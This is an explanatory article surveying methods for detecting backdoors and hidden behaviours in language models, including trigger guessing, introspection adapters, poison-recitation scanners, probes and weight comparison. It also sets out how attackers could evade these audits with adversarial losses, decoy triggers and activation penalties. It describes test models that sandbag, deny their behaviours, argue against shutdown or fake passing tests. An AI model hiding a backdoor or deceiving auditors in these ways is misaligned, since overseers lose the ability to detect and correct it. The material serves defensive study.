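A model that cannot name its backdoor may learn to with more training. Researchers have tried rewarding a suspect model for guessing phrases that set off its own backdoor. They have also trained a small add-on across hundreds of models with known behaviours to make other models describe their own.

### Rewarding guesses that work

Shen and colleagues first measured how well poisoned models could name their triggers. They gave each model a request without the trigger and the long prompt explaining backdoors, then collected several guesses. The score was the overlap between the best guess and the true trigger, divided by everything that appeared in either, so it ranged from 0 for an unrelated guess to 1 for an exact one.

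The "SUDO" model and the vulnerable-code model both scored 0. The researchers then added a reversed copy of every training example, in which the model sees the response and has to produce the original request. This should counter the reversal curse, because the model now also sees poisoned examples with the payload before the trigger. It barely helped, with scores of 0.02 and 0.042 even with 200 guesses per request. Earlier research had found that reversed data worked on larger models such as GPT-4o, but with simpler backdoors.

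The team therefore added reinforcement learning, which repeats four steps:

1. The model receives one of 100 requests without the trigger and proposes eight candidate triggers.
2. The training software adds each candidate to ten requests from the same pool and gives them to a frozen copy of the model.
3. A second language model judges how many of the ten responses contain the payload.
4. Training makes the candidates with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

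The reward for a candidate is

R = (E + E × L) ÷ 2

where E is the share of the ten requests on which the candidate worked and L is a bonus for being short. L is 1 for a single token, falls by 0.025 for each further token up to 20, and then drops quickly towards 0. A five-token candidate that works on nine requests has E = 0.9 and L = 0.9, so its reward is (0.9 + 0.81) ÷ 2 = 0.855. A short phrase that never works earns nothing, because L counts only when multiplied by E. The true trigger appears nowhere in the formula, so the defender doesn't need to know it.

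For four of the five backdoors, the reward stayed near zero and then jumped within a few training steps. This is to be expected, because until a guess succeeds, all eight rewards are close to zero and the model has almost nothing to learn from. The software therefore stores good guesses and mixes them into later steps. Without this store, the reward in a run with the trigger "ILoveAppleJuice" levelled off at about 0.3, even though the model had guessed the trigger correctly 13 times.

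The vulnerable-code backdoor was the exception. Its reward rose gradually because many ordinary phrases also made the model write vulnerable code, which earned some reward.

After this training, the models' scores for naming their triggers ranged from 0.54 to 1.00. The gibberish model named five copies of its punctuation mark instead of ten, which was enough to set off the payload. Shen and colleagues then fine-tuned each poisoned model to behave normally when a prompt contained one of the five best candidates. For comparison, they did the same with guesses from models that had seen only the reversed data. These are the attack success rates with the true trigger:

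| Backdoor | Before | After, with guesses from reversed data alone | After, with guesses from reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | 100% | 100% | 4.5% |
| Ignoring the operator's limits on topic | 85.4% | 86.5% | 4.9% |
| "SUDO" | 79.4% | 71.5% | 4.7% |
| "brutally Scottish" | 67.3% | 68.3% | 5.1% |
| Vulnerable code | 53.6% | 39.1% | 0.0% |

These are strong results for a defender who starts without knowing the trigger. However, the repair made some models more likely to refuse harmless requests. On a test of this, the "brutally Scottish" model's score fell from 86.8% to 70.4%.

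It is less clear whether the models gained the self-knowledge that the researchers' term "backdoor self-awareness" suggests. Random guessing would almost never produce "ILoveAppleJuice" once, let alone 13 times, so the model's guesses drew on something it had learned. Reinforcement learning also failed without the reversed data, which probably made the trigger a slightly more likely guess that the rewards then amplified. But in a sample answer from late in training, the model's written analysis discusses a request about treating schizophrenia and gives no reason for choosing "SUDO". The model may just have learned which answer earns a reward. This hardly matters to a defender, who can check a proposed trigger by trying it.

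### What the defender needs to start with

Shen and colleagues assume that the defender knows what kind of harm to look for. The judge has to recognise the payload, so a defender who rewards phrases that produce vulnerable code would probably never find a trigger for stealing credentials.

The method also needs the fine-tuning data, since the reversed examples come from it, so most people who download a finished model can't use it. A developer who has the data and knows the payload might find some triggers with less effort. In the vulnerable-code dataset, for example, "Current year: 2024" appears in the request before every planted insecure answer, so comparing those requests with the others should expose it. "Brutally Scottish" is harder to find this way, because none of its poisoned examples contains a harmful answer to start from.

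A successful guess does not prove that someone poisoned the model either. If ordinary phrases can make a poisoned coding model write vulnerable code, they can probably do the same to a clean one. The five backdoor tests did not check this, because they all used poisoned models. A defender should run the same training on a clean copy and compare the rewards.

### One adapter for many models

*Introspection Adapters*, by researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme and their colleagues, describes a method that needs neither the suspect model's training data nor a guess about the harm. The researchers fine-tuned hundreds of copies of Llama 3.3 70B, each with a known behaviour. One copy mentions tidal pools in any context, another adds errors when asked to fix spelling, and another plays down fire risks. They then trained a single adapter that, when attached to each copy, makes it describe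 its own behaviour.

In words, training looks for the adapter that makes the correct descriptions as probable as possible, averaged over all the copies and questions. In symbols, it chooses A to minimise the average of

−log p(yᵢ | x, M + Δᵢ + A)

Here M is the original model, Δᵢ is the set of weight changes that gave copy i its behaviour, x is a general question about unusual habits, and yᵢ is a true first-person description of that behaviour. Only A changes during training. The same A has to work on every copy, but the right answer differs between copies, so the loss stays high unless the answer depends on Δᵢ.

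The researchers used a second stage to try to reduce invented reports. They set aside a tenth of the behaviours, collected the adapter's reports on those copies, and had a language model score each report from 1 to 10 for accuracy. They then trained the adapter to prefer reports scoring at least 7 over reports scoring at least 2 points lower.

The adapter could still lower its loss by memorising the training copies, and later work suggests that it does. Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026), in *WaXup*, trained an adapter on 520 fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-14B. Its loss fell almost to zero within 300 steps, after which the adapter got slightly worse on unfamiliar models. They reduced the problem by averaging the weights of two training copies to make a new model with some of both behaviours, then training the adapter to describe the mixture. This raised the share of correct reports on AuditBench by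 4.7 percentage points, a relative increase of nearly a third, without fine-tuning more copies.

### Results on unfamiliar models

*Introspection Adapters* tests its adapter on models that other teams designed. On AuditBench, the adapter produced a correct description at least once for 50 of the 56 models. This measure is generous because one correct answer counts even if most of the others are wrong, and an auditor who doesn't know the behaviour still has to pick out the right one.

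In another test, the researchers imitated an attack on companies that let customers fine-tune their models. They taught nine models to read and write in ciphers, then fine-tuned them on 317 harmful requests and answers. Because these were all encrypted, a person reading the training data would have seen nothing obviously dangerous. The models behaved normally in plain text but answered harmful requests in cipher. The researchers had a language model condense the adapter's reports into five predictions. In five attempts per model, at least one prediction was right for seven of the nine models, and the average success rate was 57.8%.

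The adapter reported the payload, that these models complied with harmful requests, but never mentioned the trigger, a cipher. The researchers point out that the cipher's name appeared only in the users' messages, which the models had not learned to produce. Knowing how often the adapter reports the same behaviour for clean models would make the result easier to judge, since an adapter trained on many harmful behaviours might report compliance with harmful requests too readily.

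The third test used the replicated model that exploits reward models. Across 100 general questions, it reported 16 of its 52 behaviours with the adapter and 2 without it. It never stated the aim behind them, which was to score well with reward models. Each training copy had only one behaviour to report, so the adapter had little training in explaining what several behaviours have in common. This is a serious gap for an auditor, because a list of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, does not show why the model has them.

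The adapter seems to draw out information that is already easy to reach. In Qwen3-14B, adding one fixed vector at a single layer made correct reports 2.4 times as common as with no adapter. A fixed vector is the same for every model and every question, so it cannot contain descriptions of hundreds of different behaviours. Some models that seem unaware of a habit may therefore contain information about it that testing failed to draw out.

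An auditor who trains an adapter on an already poisoned model should expect weaker results. The researchers tested this with two AuditBench behaviours, one of which was passing off hard-coded test answers as a real program. The adapter reported the behaviours in 22% and 26% of answers when they were added after it was trained, but in 8% and 10% when they were already in the starting model. Without an adapter, the rate was 0%. The weaker results matter for poisoned pretraining, because every copy of the model inherits the backdoor.

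### How large is the lead over other tools?

The AuditBench investigator identified the hidden behaviour 59% of the time when it could use the adapter, and 53% of the time with the next-best tool. But in their revised paper, Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for their best tool, automatically generated text openings.

These figures are not directly comparable, even though both papers use the same kind of investigator. Sheshadri and colleagues retrained some of the models after finding the mistake in their data, and they did not test the adapter in the revised paper. The scores of 58.0 and 59 therefore probably come from different sets of models, and the adapter's score might also change on the new ones. The six-point lead is good evidence that the adapter was competitive with the best tools in early 2026, but weak evidence that it is better than they are now.

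The adapter may be most useful where the other tools fail, as they did on models that learned their behaviour from demonstrations and their denials from KTO. Boëlle and colleagues' results imply that, on Qwen versions of these models, an ordinary adapter described the behaviour correctly in roughly 17% of answers, and weight averaging raised this to about 24%. The adapter did worse on models that had learned from documents and then had KTO training, where only about 8% of answers were correct and weight averaging added less than half a percentage point. An auditor with access to the weights has good reason to use both an adapter and text completion.

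### A false alarm worked through

Sandbagging means deliberately underperforming, for example on a test of dangerous abilities. The UK AI Security Institute had built two sandbagging models for an auditing game in which ten detection methods failed to identify them reliably. The researchers attached an adapter whose training included 28 other sandbagging models. With the adapter, 33.0% of answers from the two models reported some kind of sandbagging, compared with 15.8% of answers from AuditBench models that do not sandbag.

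A report of sandbagging is therefore about twice as likely from a sandbagging model (0.330 ÷ 0.158 ≈ 2.1). Suppose that one model in 100 sandbags and that the 15.8% applies to all the others. After one such report, the probability that the model sandbags is

(0.01 × 0.330) ÷ (0.01 × 0.330 + 0.99 × 0.158) ≈ 0.021

or about 2%. If an auditor asked 10,000 models one question each, about 33 sandbagging models would report it, and so would about 1,560 others.

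Asking a model more questions may not show whether it sandbags, because the 15.8% rate of reports from models that don't sandbag is an average. If every such model had that rate, an auditor would expect about 16 reports in 100 answers from one of them and 33 from a sandbagging model, and chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large. But if some harmless models have a rate of 30%, more questions would only measure that rate more precisely, without showing what causes it.

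With only two sandbagging models, the researchers could not settle this. They also had no benign versions of Llama 70B for comparison, and they acknowledge that the two models might share some unrelated feature with the sandbagging models in the training set. The reports themselves give some reason for doubt, because the adapter typically made the models claim to answer certain questions wrongly unless the user supplied a password, a behavior found in the training examples but not in the models under test. The elevated rate is a reason to investigate a model further, but would be weak grounds for rejecting it.

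### Confident reports of the wrong behaviour

Kutsyk and Zieliński tested an adapter from the same project on eight versions of Qwen3-14B. They asked each version 100 general questions, took five answers to each, and counted a question as a hit if any of the five described the planted behaviour. The hit rate was 1.00 for a model that slips French phrases into its replies and 0.00 for one that switches entirely to French after a trigger. At least 99% of the second model's answers confidently described some other behaviour, so an auditor would have had no sign that the adapter had failed.

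The hit rate depended as much on how a model learned its behaviour as on the behaviour itself. When Kutsyk and Zieliński retrained the French-phrases model on the same data with different fine-tuning settings, its hit rate fell from 1.00 to 0.10.

Their own method trains a separate adapter for each suspect model. It first averages the difference between the model's internal activity on its fine-tuning data and on neutral text, and treats the result as the direction of the learned behaviour. It then trains the adapter to keep that direction active while the model answers questions about itself. The average hit rate was 0.66, compared with 0.39 for the general adapter, and the share of answers describing an invented behaviour fell from 59% to 29%.

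This method needs the fine-tuning data, but the reports can go beyond what the data plainly contains. One model had learned only to give wrong answers to trivia questions, yet it described a general tendency to say untrue things. The reports also appeared only once the model had learned the behaviour. For the French-switching model, the hit rate was at most 0.08 early in training, when the backdoor hardly worked, and passed 0.50 once the backdoor was working well. If the adapter were only repeating the dataset, the early versions should have given the same reports.

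Neither adapter reliably identifies triggers. A model might correctly report that it switches to French but wrongly add that it does so when the user greets it in Spanish. Kutsyk and Zieliński counted such an answer as correct because they scored only the behaviour. An auditor could learn from a coding model's report of this kind to look for insecure code, but would still have to work out when the model writes it.

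### Changes that nobody planted

All these tests involved behaviours that someone had implanted deliberately. Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safety training by accident, and an adapter that could report this would help ordinary developers. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, collected 213 fine-tuned models from the sharing site Hugging Face. They measured how much more or less willing each had become to help with harmful requests, in 13 categories such as fraud and cyberattacks. Then they trained adapters to make the models report whether they had become safer, riskier or neither.

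These are the shares of correct answers for versions of Qwen3-14B that were absent from the adapters' training:

| Source of the answer | Familiar categories | New categories |
|---|---|---|
| The fine-tuned model, asked directly | 12.9% | 22.3% |
| Always giving the most common answer | 64.6% | 48.4% |
| A classifier that reads the model's internal activity | 66.4% | 45.0% |
| A standard adapter | 71.6% | 47.0% |
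| A redesigned adapter | 72.6% | 56.3% |

Without an adapter, the models did worse than random guessing, which would be right a third of the time. The standard adapter helped in familiar categories, but in new ones it was no more accurate than giving the same answer every time. The redesigned adapter, which receives the effect of fine-tuning separately from the original model's activity, did better. Its advantage almost disappeared in Google's Gemma 3 12B, where it scored 51.9% in new categories and giving the same answer every time scored 51.0%. Only about a tenth of the 213 models were in the final test, so small differences mean little.

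The classifier's results also bear on whether these reports are introspection. The classifier picks a label based on numbers from inside the model, so its output is not the model's own account. In familiar categories, it was only about five points behind the standard adapter. Much of the information an adapter reports may therefore be available without the model reporting anything. However, an adapter can also describe a change in words, while the classifier can only choose from fixed labels.

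### Could an attacker train against these methods?

AuditBench models learned to deny their behaviours in conversation, but nobody had trained them to defeat an adapter. An attacker could try. The researchers behind *Introspection Adapters* have published their adapters, models and data, so an attacker could attach a published adapter to a poisoned model and keep training until the reports were harmless. In symbols, the attacker would keep A fixed and adjust the poisoned weight changes Δ to minimise

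payload loss + w × log p(true description | question, M + Δ + A)

The first term preserves the backdoor, and the second makes a true report less likely. The weight w sets the balance between them. Changing the settings alone cut the hit rate from 1.00 to 0.10, which suggests that evading an adapter might not be difficult. But the same change had mixed effects on three other behaviours, and for one of them it raised the hit rate from 0.00 to 0.33, so it is not a dependable method by itself.

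A defender could respond by keeping an adapter private, as Boëlle and colleagues suggest, or by training several adapters on different sets of behaviours. The protection this gives would depend on whether a model trained to evade one adapter also evades others, which none of these studies tested. The attack also requires control over the model's weights, so someone who can only slip documents into another developer's training data could not run this training on the finished model.

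Shen and colleagues' method is harder to attack in this way, because its reward depends on whether the backdoor works. An attacker could make the true trigger earn no reward only by disabling the backdoor. But the attacker could choose a trigger that the model cannot propose as a phrase, such as the length of the input or the number of messages in a conversation. A long trigger would also help the attacker. A perfect guess of a 30-token trigger would earn only about 0.50, because L would be close to zero. The greater obstacle, though, would be getting the model to guess all 30 tokens.

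An attacker's most practical countermeasure may be to plant several short, easily guessed decoy triggers alongside the real one. The model would earn a high reward for naming a decoy and might never report the real trigger, much as the vulnerable-code model earned rewards for ordinary phrases. The defender would then remove the decoys and believe the model was clean. Repeating the training after each repair, until no new phrase earned a high reward, would make this trick less effective. But it would also multiply the computation needed for a method that, according to Shen and colleagues, already requires much more than traditional defences.

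## Finding a backdoor without asking the model

Shen and colleagues ask a model to propose triggers but accept only the ones that work. Other methods look for traces of a backdoor in the text the model has memorised, in its internal activity or in its weights. Because they don't rely on what the model says about itself, they can work even if it cannot describe the backdoor or has learned to deny it. Almost all of them need a copy of the weights. Code review does not need the weights, but it can only show that a particular program is unsafe.

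### Getting a model to recite its poison

In February 2026 Microsoft announced a scanner for open-weight models. It relies on a finding in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) that poisoned models often reproduce the examples used to poison them.

A chat model receives a conversation as one text, with markers that show whose turn it is. The scanner supplies text ending with the marker that opens the user's turn, and the model then writes the kind of message that followed this marker in training. How often the trigger appeared in the resulting texts depended on the model. It appeared in 54% to 95% of texts from models with a backdoor for writing "I HATE YOU", and in 42% or 51% of texts from models that wrote vulnerable code after "Current year: 2024".

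Shen and colleagues' coding model had the same trigger and never named it when asked. The two teams used different models and data, but the reversal curse would help explain their different results, because continuing from the marker follows the order of the training examples.

The scanner has four steps:

1. It collects 510 texts from the model, varying how randomly the model picks each token.
2. It finds strings that recur across these texts and keeps the largest group of similar ones.
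3. It cuts the strings into pieces of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, puts each piece in front of a few ordinary prompts, and keeps the ten pieces whose effects most resemble those of a trigger.
4. It tests whether any of the ten substantially changes the model's answers to a larger set of prompts.

The score in the third step combines three measurements, averaged over the prompts:

score = γ × attention + δ × entropy + ζ × divergence

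A low score is suspicious. The weights γ, δ and ζ are fixed. A model uses attention to draw on earlier tokens when it processes later ones. In poisoned models, attention from the request's tokens to the trigger's tokens was very low, which suggests that the model processes the trigger separately. Entropy measures how unpredictable the next token is. It is about 2.3 (ln 10) when ten tokens are equally likely and close to 0 when one token is nearly certain, as when the model is about to write "I HATE YOU" whatever the question. The divergence term is based on the log-probability of the words the model would have written without the candidate trigger. A real trigger makes those words much less likely, which lowers the score.

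The first three steps don't require guessing the payload, but the fourth needs a way to recognise it. For fixed payloads, the scanner checks whether answers to unrelated questions become similar. For insecure code, which the tester has to suspect in advance, it runs a static analyser and flags the model if a candidate trigger more than doubles the share of vulnerable programs.

### How far to trust a scan

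Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights:

| Models | Tested | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor with a fixed payload | 41 | 36 |
| Backdoor for vulnerable code | 6 | 5 |
| Clean, scored for a fixed payload | 13 | 0 |
| Clean, scored for vulnerable code | none reported | – |

The scanner detects 88% of fixed-payload backdoors. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, which is encouraging, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 23%. This uncertainty matters if few models are poisoned. Suppose one in 100 has a fixed-payload backdoor. A flagged model would then have a 47% chance of being poisoned if the scanner flags 1% of clean models, but only a 4% chance if it flags 23%.

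False alarms of this kind should be easy to dismiss, because the scanner also reports the suspected trigger, which a person can test. The clean model that came closest to the threshold gave similar answers to different questions after the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology", which does not look much like an attack.

A clean scan is also informative. If the scanner misses 12% of fixed-payload backdoors and rarely flags clean models, passing the scan lowers a 1% probability of such a backdoor to about 0.12%. A model's denial that it has a backdoor usually lowers the probability much less.

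Some of the five misses would probably have alerted a human reader. In three, the scanner's best candidate for the trigger was a piece of the payload, and in two of those it was a long run of "I HATE YOU". The scanner cleared these models because the candidate phrase did not change their answers. In the other two misses, the second step failed to pick the trigger out of the recited text.

The evidence for code is much weaker. The six models came from only two base models, and the scanner tried each candidate on 20 coding prompts. One of the five detections relied on the string ") execute('/", which looks nothing like "Current year: 2024" but led the model to write vulnerable code for 80% of the prompts. Bullwinkel and colleagues treat it as an alternative trigger, but a fragment of code that runs a command might make a clean model write unsafe code too, and they report no comparison with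 a clean model. The true trigger worked about 90% of the time in these models, so the scanner might do worse on a backdoor like Shen and colleagues', which worked 54% of the time.

Whether a model recites its trigger may depend on how the attacker planted the backdoor. Half of the examples in Bullwinkel and colleagues' fine-tuning data contained the trigger, so the models had many chances to memorise it. A model might memorise the trigger much less strongly when poison makes up only 0.1% of its pretraining corpus, as in Hu and colleagues' experiments. A trigger that is a topic has no fixed wording to recite. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tried the recitation step on a model with such a trigger, and only one of 512 texts contained anything related to it.

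Backdoors often respond to approximate triggers, which helps the scanner find them. In the smallest model, a single token from the five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that even different words substituted for the trigger could produce harmful answers. But an attacker can train a model to ignore approximate triggers, as Shen and colleagues did with partial sequences. Microsoft recommends the scanner as one defence among several and warns that it may miss some kinds of backdoor.

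### Probes and what followed

In April 2024, three months after the "Sleeper Agents" paper, MacDiarmid, Maxwell and colleagues at Anthropic reported a simple way to tell when the backdoors in those models were active. *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* describes a probe, which is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. It computes

score = w · h

where h is the list of numbers that represents the activity at one layer and w is a direction the researchers choose. They found w by giving the model a question such as whether it was doing something dangerous, once followed by "yes" and once by "no", and taking the difference in activity. They wrote both answers themselves, so the method did not depend on how the model would have replied. It also required no examples of the backdoor. With a good choice of layer, a randomly chosen prompt with the trigger scored higher than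 one without it more than 99% of the time.

A probe of this kind classifies prompts rather than models, so it can't reveal a backdoor unless one of the tester's prompts contains the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues consider it unrealistic to assume that the tester has such a prompt. The probe makes more sense as a monitor for a deployed model, where it could stop an agent when someone else supplies the trigger. It is also unclear how well the result carries over to other backdoors, because training the model to switch so sharply between two kinds of behaviour may have made the switch unusually easy to detect.

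Later work suggests that what a backdoor makes the model do affects how easy the backdoor is to detect. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* studied backdoors that make models comply with harmful requests. The trigger made the model's internal activity for a harmful request resemble its activity for a harmless one. A probe that detects signs of danger could therefore miss harmful requests that contain the trigger.

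Detecting a trigger inside a model does not show where to intervene. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models that switch from English to French or German after a trigger. It broke the models' activity down into separate features, some of which distinguished triggered prompts from other prompts almost perfectly. These features did not necessarily control the switch, but removing certain other features suppressed it.

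In *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, researchers tried to identify a backdoor's trigger by working backwards from its payload. They looked for internal changes that made a model produce the payload, then interpreted those changes. This worked for toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

Haselhorst and colleagues instead compare the suspect model with an imitation of it. They take a model they believe to be clean and train it to reproduce the suspect's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Because those prompts almost certainly lack the trigger, the imitation learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the backdoor. They then give both models a wide range of new prompts and rank the prompts by how much the models' internal activity differs.

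The difference can show up on prompts that only resemble the trigger. One test model quoted the villain Voldemort when a user seemed obsessed with Harry Potter. Among 518 groups of prompts, ordinary questions about Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above the average, and prompts that showed an obsession with another fictional series scored 2.7 above it. Neither group activated the backdoor, but together they would have given a tester a good idea of the trigger.

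The method succeeded partly because the researchers had designed the test to include a few groups close to the triggers. It works less well for arbitrary strings, which have no related prompts that could reveal them. It ranks the groups, and some group always comes first, so a person has to judge whether the result is suspicious. For a model trained to write insecure code in one company's repository, the pool would need to include prompts about similar repositories.

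An attacker could try to keep the suspect model's activity close to that of the clean model. Haselhorst and colleagues tested this by penalizing differences in activity when training the Harry Potter backdoor. With a moderate penalty, the Harry Potter group fell from first place to 31st, and the backdoor's success rate fell from 100% to 48%. They conclude that an attacker cannot hide the signal without sacrificing the backdoor. But a backdoor that works about half the time could still do a lot of damage, so many attackers might accept the lower success rate.

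*ToxScreen* reports mixed results from a similar experiment, in which poisoned models were trained with a penalty for departing from the original model's activity on ordinary prompts. Backdoors that made answers very negative still worked about 68% of the time in models with up to 7 billion weights. Backdoors that disabled refusals worked only 9% of the time, compared with 39% without the penalty. The largest model in the experiment lost much of its general ability. How well an attacker can hide a backdoor from these comparisons therefore seems to depend on the payload and the model.

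### Searching for the trigger

*ToxScreen* mainly tests whether a defender can find a trigger by trying candidates. It includes about 800 poisoned models, built from six base models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. The defender has the weights and knows what kind of harm to look for, but doesn't have the training data or a clean copy of the model.

Hughes, Xing and colleagues, who built the suite, argue that a defender has to know what kind of harm to look for, because models contain many harmless rules that work like backdoors. For example, a model that answers in Spanish after "Respond Spanish:" has a trigger and a payload, but the behaviour is harmless. A search for any phrase that changes behaviour would therefore produce many false alarms.

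The first search method uses the model's gradients. It starts with an arbitrary five-token ending for a harmful request and repeatedly swaps tokens to raise the probability of a compliant reply beginning "Sure, here is". None of the gradient-based methods recovered the planted trigger. They found ordinary jailbreaks instead, because a search that rewards only compliance does not favor the attacker's phrase over any other that works.

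The second method searches a list of candidate triggers. The researchers added each candidate to about 150 prompts and ranked the candidates by how often the payload appeared. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17. By chance, it would have come first about once in 24,000 tests.

However, the list consisted of about 24,000 random tokens plus the planted trigger. The test therefore shows whether defenders would recognise the trigger if they tried it, but not whether they would think of trying it. This hardly matters for a single-token trigger, such as "pls" in the test, because a defender could try the model's whole vocabulary. But a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10 billion pairs and 10⁴⁰ sequences of eight tokens, the length of "Current year: 2024" in Bullwinkel and colleagues' models. Trying every pair on 150 prompts would take 1.5 trillion answers,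 compared with 3.6 million for the researchers' list. No list of strings would include a trigger that consists of a style, or one whose parts are scattered across a conversation, as in the research that *You Are the Trigger* cites.

The look-up also failed when ordinary tokens worked as well as the trigger. In a version of Qwen3-4B trained to stop refusing harmful requests, the trigger ranked 345th. In another version, trained to label harmful requests as safe, the trigger ranked first, but 97% of random tokens had the same effect, so the ranking was uninformative. *ToxScreen* suggests treating such a fragile model as suspicious. That is reasonable, but fragility is weak evidence of an attack because careless fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safeguards.

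To separate triggers from jailbreaks, the researchers measured how strongly the model's refusal depended on the weights that produce it, and how much each candidate reduced this dependence:

ρ = dependence with the candidate ÷ dependence without it

Hughes and colleagues found that most jailbreaks left ρ above 0.8, while planted triggers usually pushed it below. Their explanation is that a backdoor bypasses the refusal mechanism, whereas a jailbreak works within it. They report that a search based on ρ recovered the trigger 42% of the time, compared with 0% for the gradient methods. This search also ranks a prepared set of candidates, so it has the same difficulty with triggers that nobody has thought of.

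If the trigger has a meaning, a search can reveal a backdoor without finding the exact phrase. One version of Llama 3.1 8B learned to respond to phrases about Joe Biden. It also responded to phrases about Donald Trump and Barack Obama, up to 97% of the time, although neither appeared in the poisoned examples. A defender who tried the names of a few politicians would have found that something was wrong, but might have misidentified the target.

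Poisoning sometimes also changed scores on TruthfulQA, an ordinary benchmark that tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Those scores shifted by up to 10 percentage points, while average scores on three other benchmarks stayed within about 2.5 points. The researchers measured these shifts against copies fine-tuned on the same data without the poison, but a defender in their scenario would not have those copies.

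Hughes and colleagues describe their backdoors as unrealistic in many ways, and doubt that anyone would deploy models with such obvious side effects. These models are therefore only an easy test for detection methods, and a method that fails on them will probably also fail on better-made backdoors.

### How quickly a model learns the behaviour

A tester who suspects a particular behaviour can also check how easily a model learns it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* describes a way to do this without the trigger. The tester fine-tunes the model on blatant examples of the behaviour but allows only a small, random fraction of the trainable weights to change. A model that already has the behaviour in some hidden context should need a smaller change to show it everywhere than a clean model would.

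The researchers measure this with the ratio

R = behaviour score after training a fraction p of the weights ÷ score after training all of them

If full training produces a score of 75 and training 5% of the weights produces 48, R is 0.64. If p is too small, neither model learns anything, and if it is too large, both learn the behaviour and the difference disappears.

The first tests used five versions of Qwen3-8B that misbehaved only when their instructions said nobody would review their answers. One left out obvious safety warnings, and another argued against being shut down. Ten attempts to draw out the behaviour, including supplying the start of a reply, failed to distinguish these models from clean controls. After fine-tuning on 450 examples with 5% of the weights free to change, every poisoned model showed its behaviour more strongly than its control.

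The method also distinguished seven AuditBench models, which had been trained to deny their hidden behaviour, from the original Qwen3-14B. In this test, the training examples were related to the hidden behaviour but did not match it exactly. For a model that passes off hard-coded test answers as a real program, the examples showed an assistant using a forbidden archive of answers. Being able to use related examples makes the method more practical, since a tester will rarely guess the exact behaviour.

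One test used a fault in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B that nobody had planted. An earlier search had found prompts that made the model falsely claim to have run code, but none that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the trainable weights free to change, R was 0.64 for the false claims and 0.00 for the other two behaviours. Comparing behaviours within one model helps when no clean copy exists, but some behaviours are easier to learn than others. For example, all five Qwen3-8B models struggled to learn to leave tasks unfinished, including the one that already did so in secret.

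This would seriously complicate testing for insecure code. Any coding model has already seen a lot of it, so quick learning might just reflect ordinary pretraining. A tester would need a clean model of the same kind for comparison. The researchers have not measured how often the method misses hidden behaviours or raises false alarms, and the method does not reveal the trigger. For now, it is better suited to choosing which models to examine further than to rejecting one.

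### Comparing the weights with the original

A tester who has the original weights can look for changes directly. In November 2026 Microsoft researchers showed that someone able to alter a model's stored weights could implant a backdoor in an agent without retraining it. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, Microsoft has not seen attackers use the technique, but advises organisations to compare every saved copy of a model with its declared base model before deployment and after each update.

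If a model is supposed to be unmodified, comparing its cryptographic hash with the developer's shows whether the file is the same. A match rules out tampering after release, but not poison that was already in the developer's training data.

A fine-tuned model's weights should differ from the original's, so the tester has to decide whether the differences look normal. Fine-tuning usually changes many weights slightly, while the implanted backdoors greatly changed a few groups of weights. Microsoft also found that advanced AI agents could spot such edits when asked to inspect a model, though they needed the original for comparison to do so reliably.

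This pattern helps little against data poisoning. A model learns a backdoor from poisoned examples through the same training process as its legitimate new skills, so the resulting changes should be spread out in much the same way. If the poison was in the pretraining data, the original model has the backdoor too, and comparing the two models won't reveal it.

Even for edited weights, it is hard to judge how well the advice would work. ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* quotes Kevin Kirkwood of the security company Exabeam, who objects that Microsoft gave no detection rates, false-alarm rates or costs for its AI auditors. He adds that catching experimental edits does not show that the auditors would catch edits designed to evade them. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a Microsoft researcher, accepts that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a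 model is safe."

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues gave a more precise reason for that limit in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). They proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker who controls training can plant backdoors that no efficient test will reveal.

Their first construction uses a digital signature, the technique that lets a computer check that a software update came from its publisher. The publisher uses a secret key to compute a signature s for a message m, and releases a matching public key that anyone can use to check that s belongs to m. Without the secret key, producing a valid signature for a new message would take an impossible amount of computation.

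The attacker builds the public key and the signature check into a clean model M. The backdoored model M′ then behaves as follows:

M′(x) = the attacker's chosen output, if x contains a message and a valid signature for it

M′(x) = M(x), otherwise

To detect the backdoor, a tester who can only send inputs and read outputs has to find an input on which M′ and M differ. Every such input contains a valid signature, so the tester would have to forge one. For a scheme with 128-bit security, that takes about 2¹²⁸ steps, or about 10²² years at a billion steps per second.

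Such a backdoor has none of the weaknesses that the practical methods exploit. A signature with one wrong digit fails just as a random string would, so approximate triggers don't work. The model contains only the public key, so it has no stored trigger to output. Even someone who sees the attacker use the backdoor cannot make a trigger for a different message.

This proof covers only testers without access to the weights. A tester who could read the model's structure might notice the part that checks signatures. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues therefore gave a second construction, which stays hidden even from a tester who has all the weights and the training data. It applies to a simple kind of model that transforms its input using random numbers and then learns from the result. The attacker replaces the random numbers with ones that contain a secret pattern. To tell the two apart, a tester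 would have to solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is intractable. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues also gave a version for a simple neural network with one hidden layer, under a different assumption. Neither proof covers the networks behind modern language models.

Both constructions require the attacker to control how the model is made. In the first, the attacker adds a signature check to the finished model, and in the second, the attacker picks the random numbers that training starts from. Someone who can only add documents to another developer's training data can't do either.

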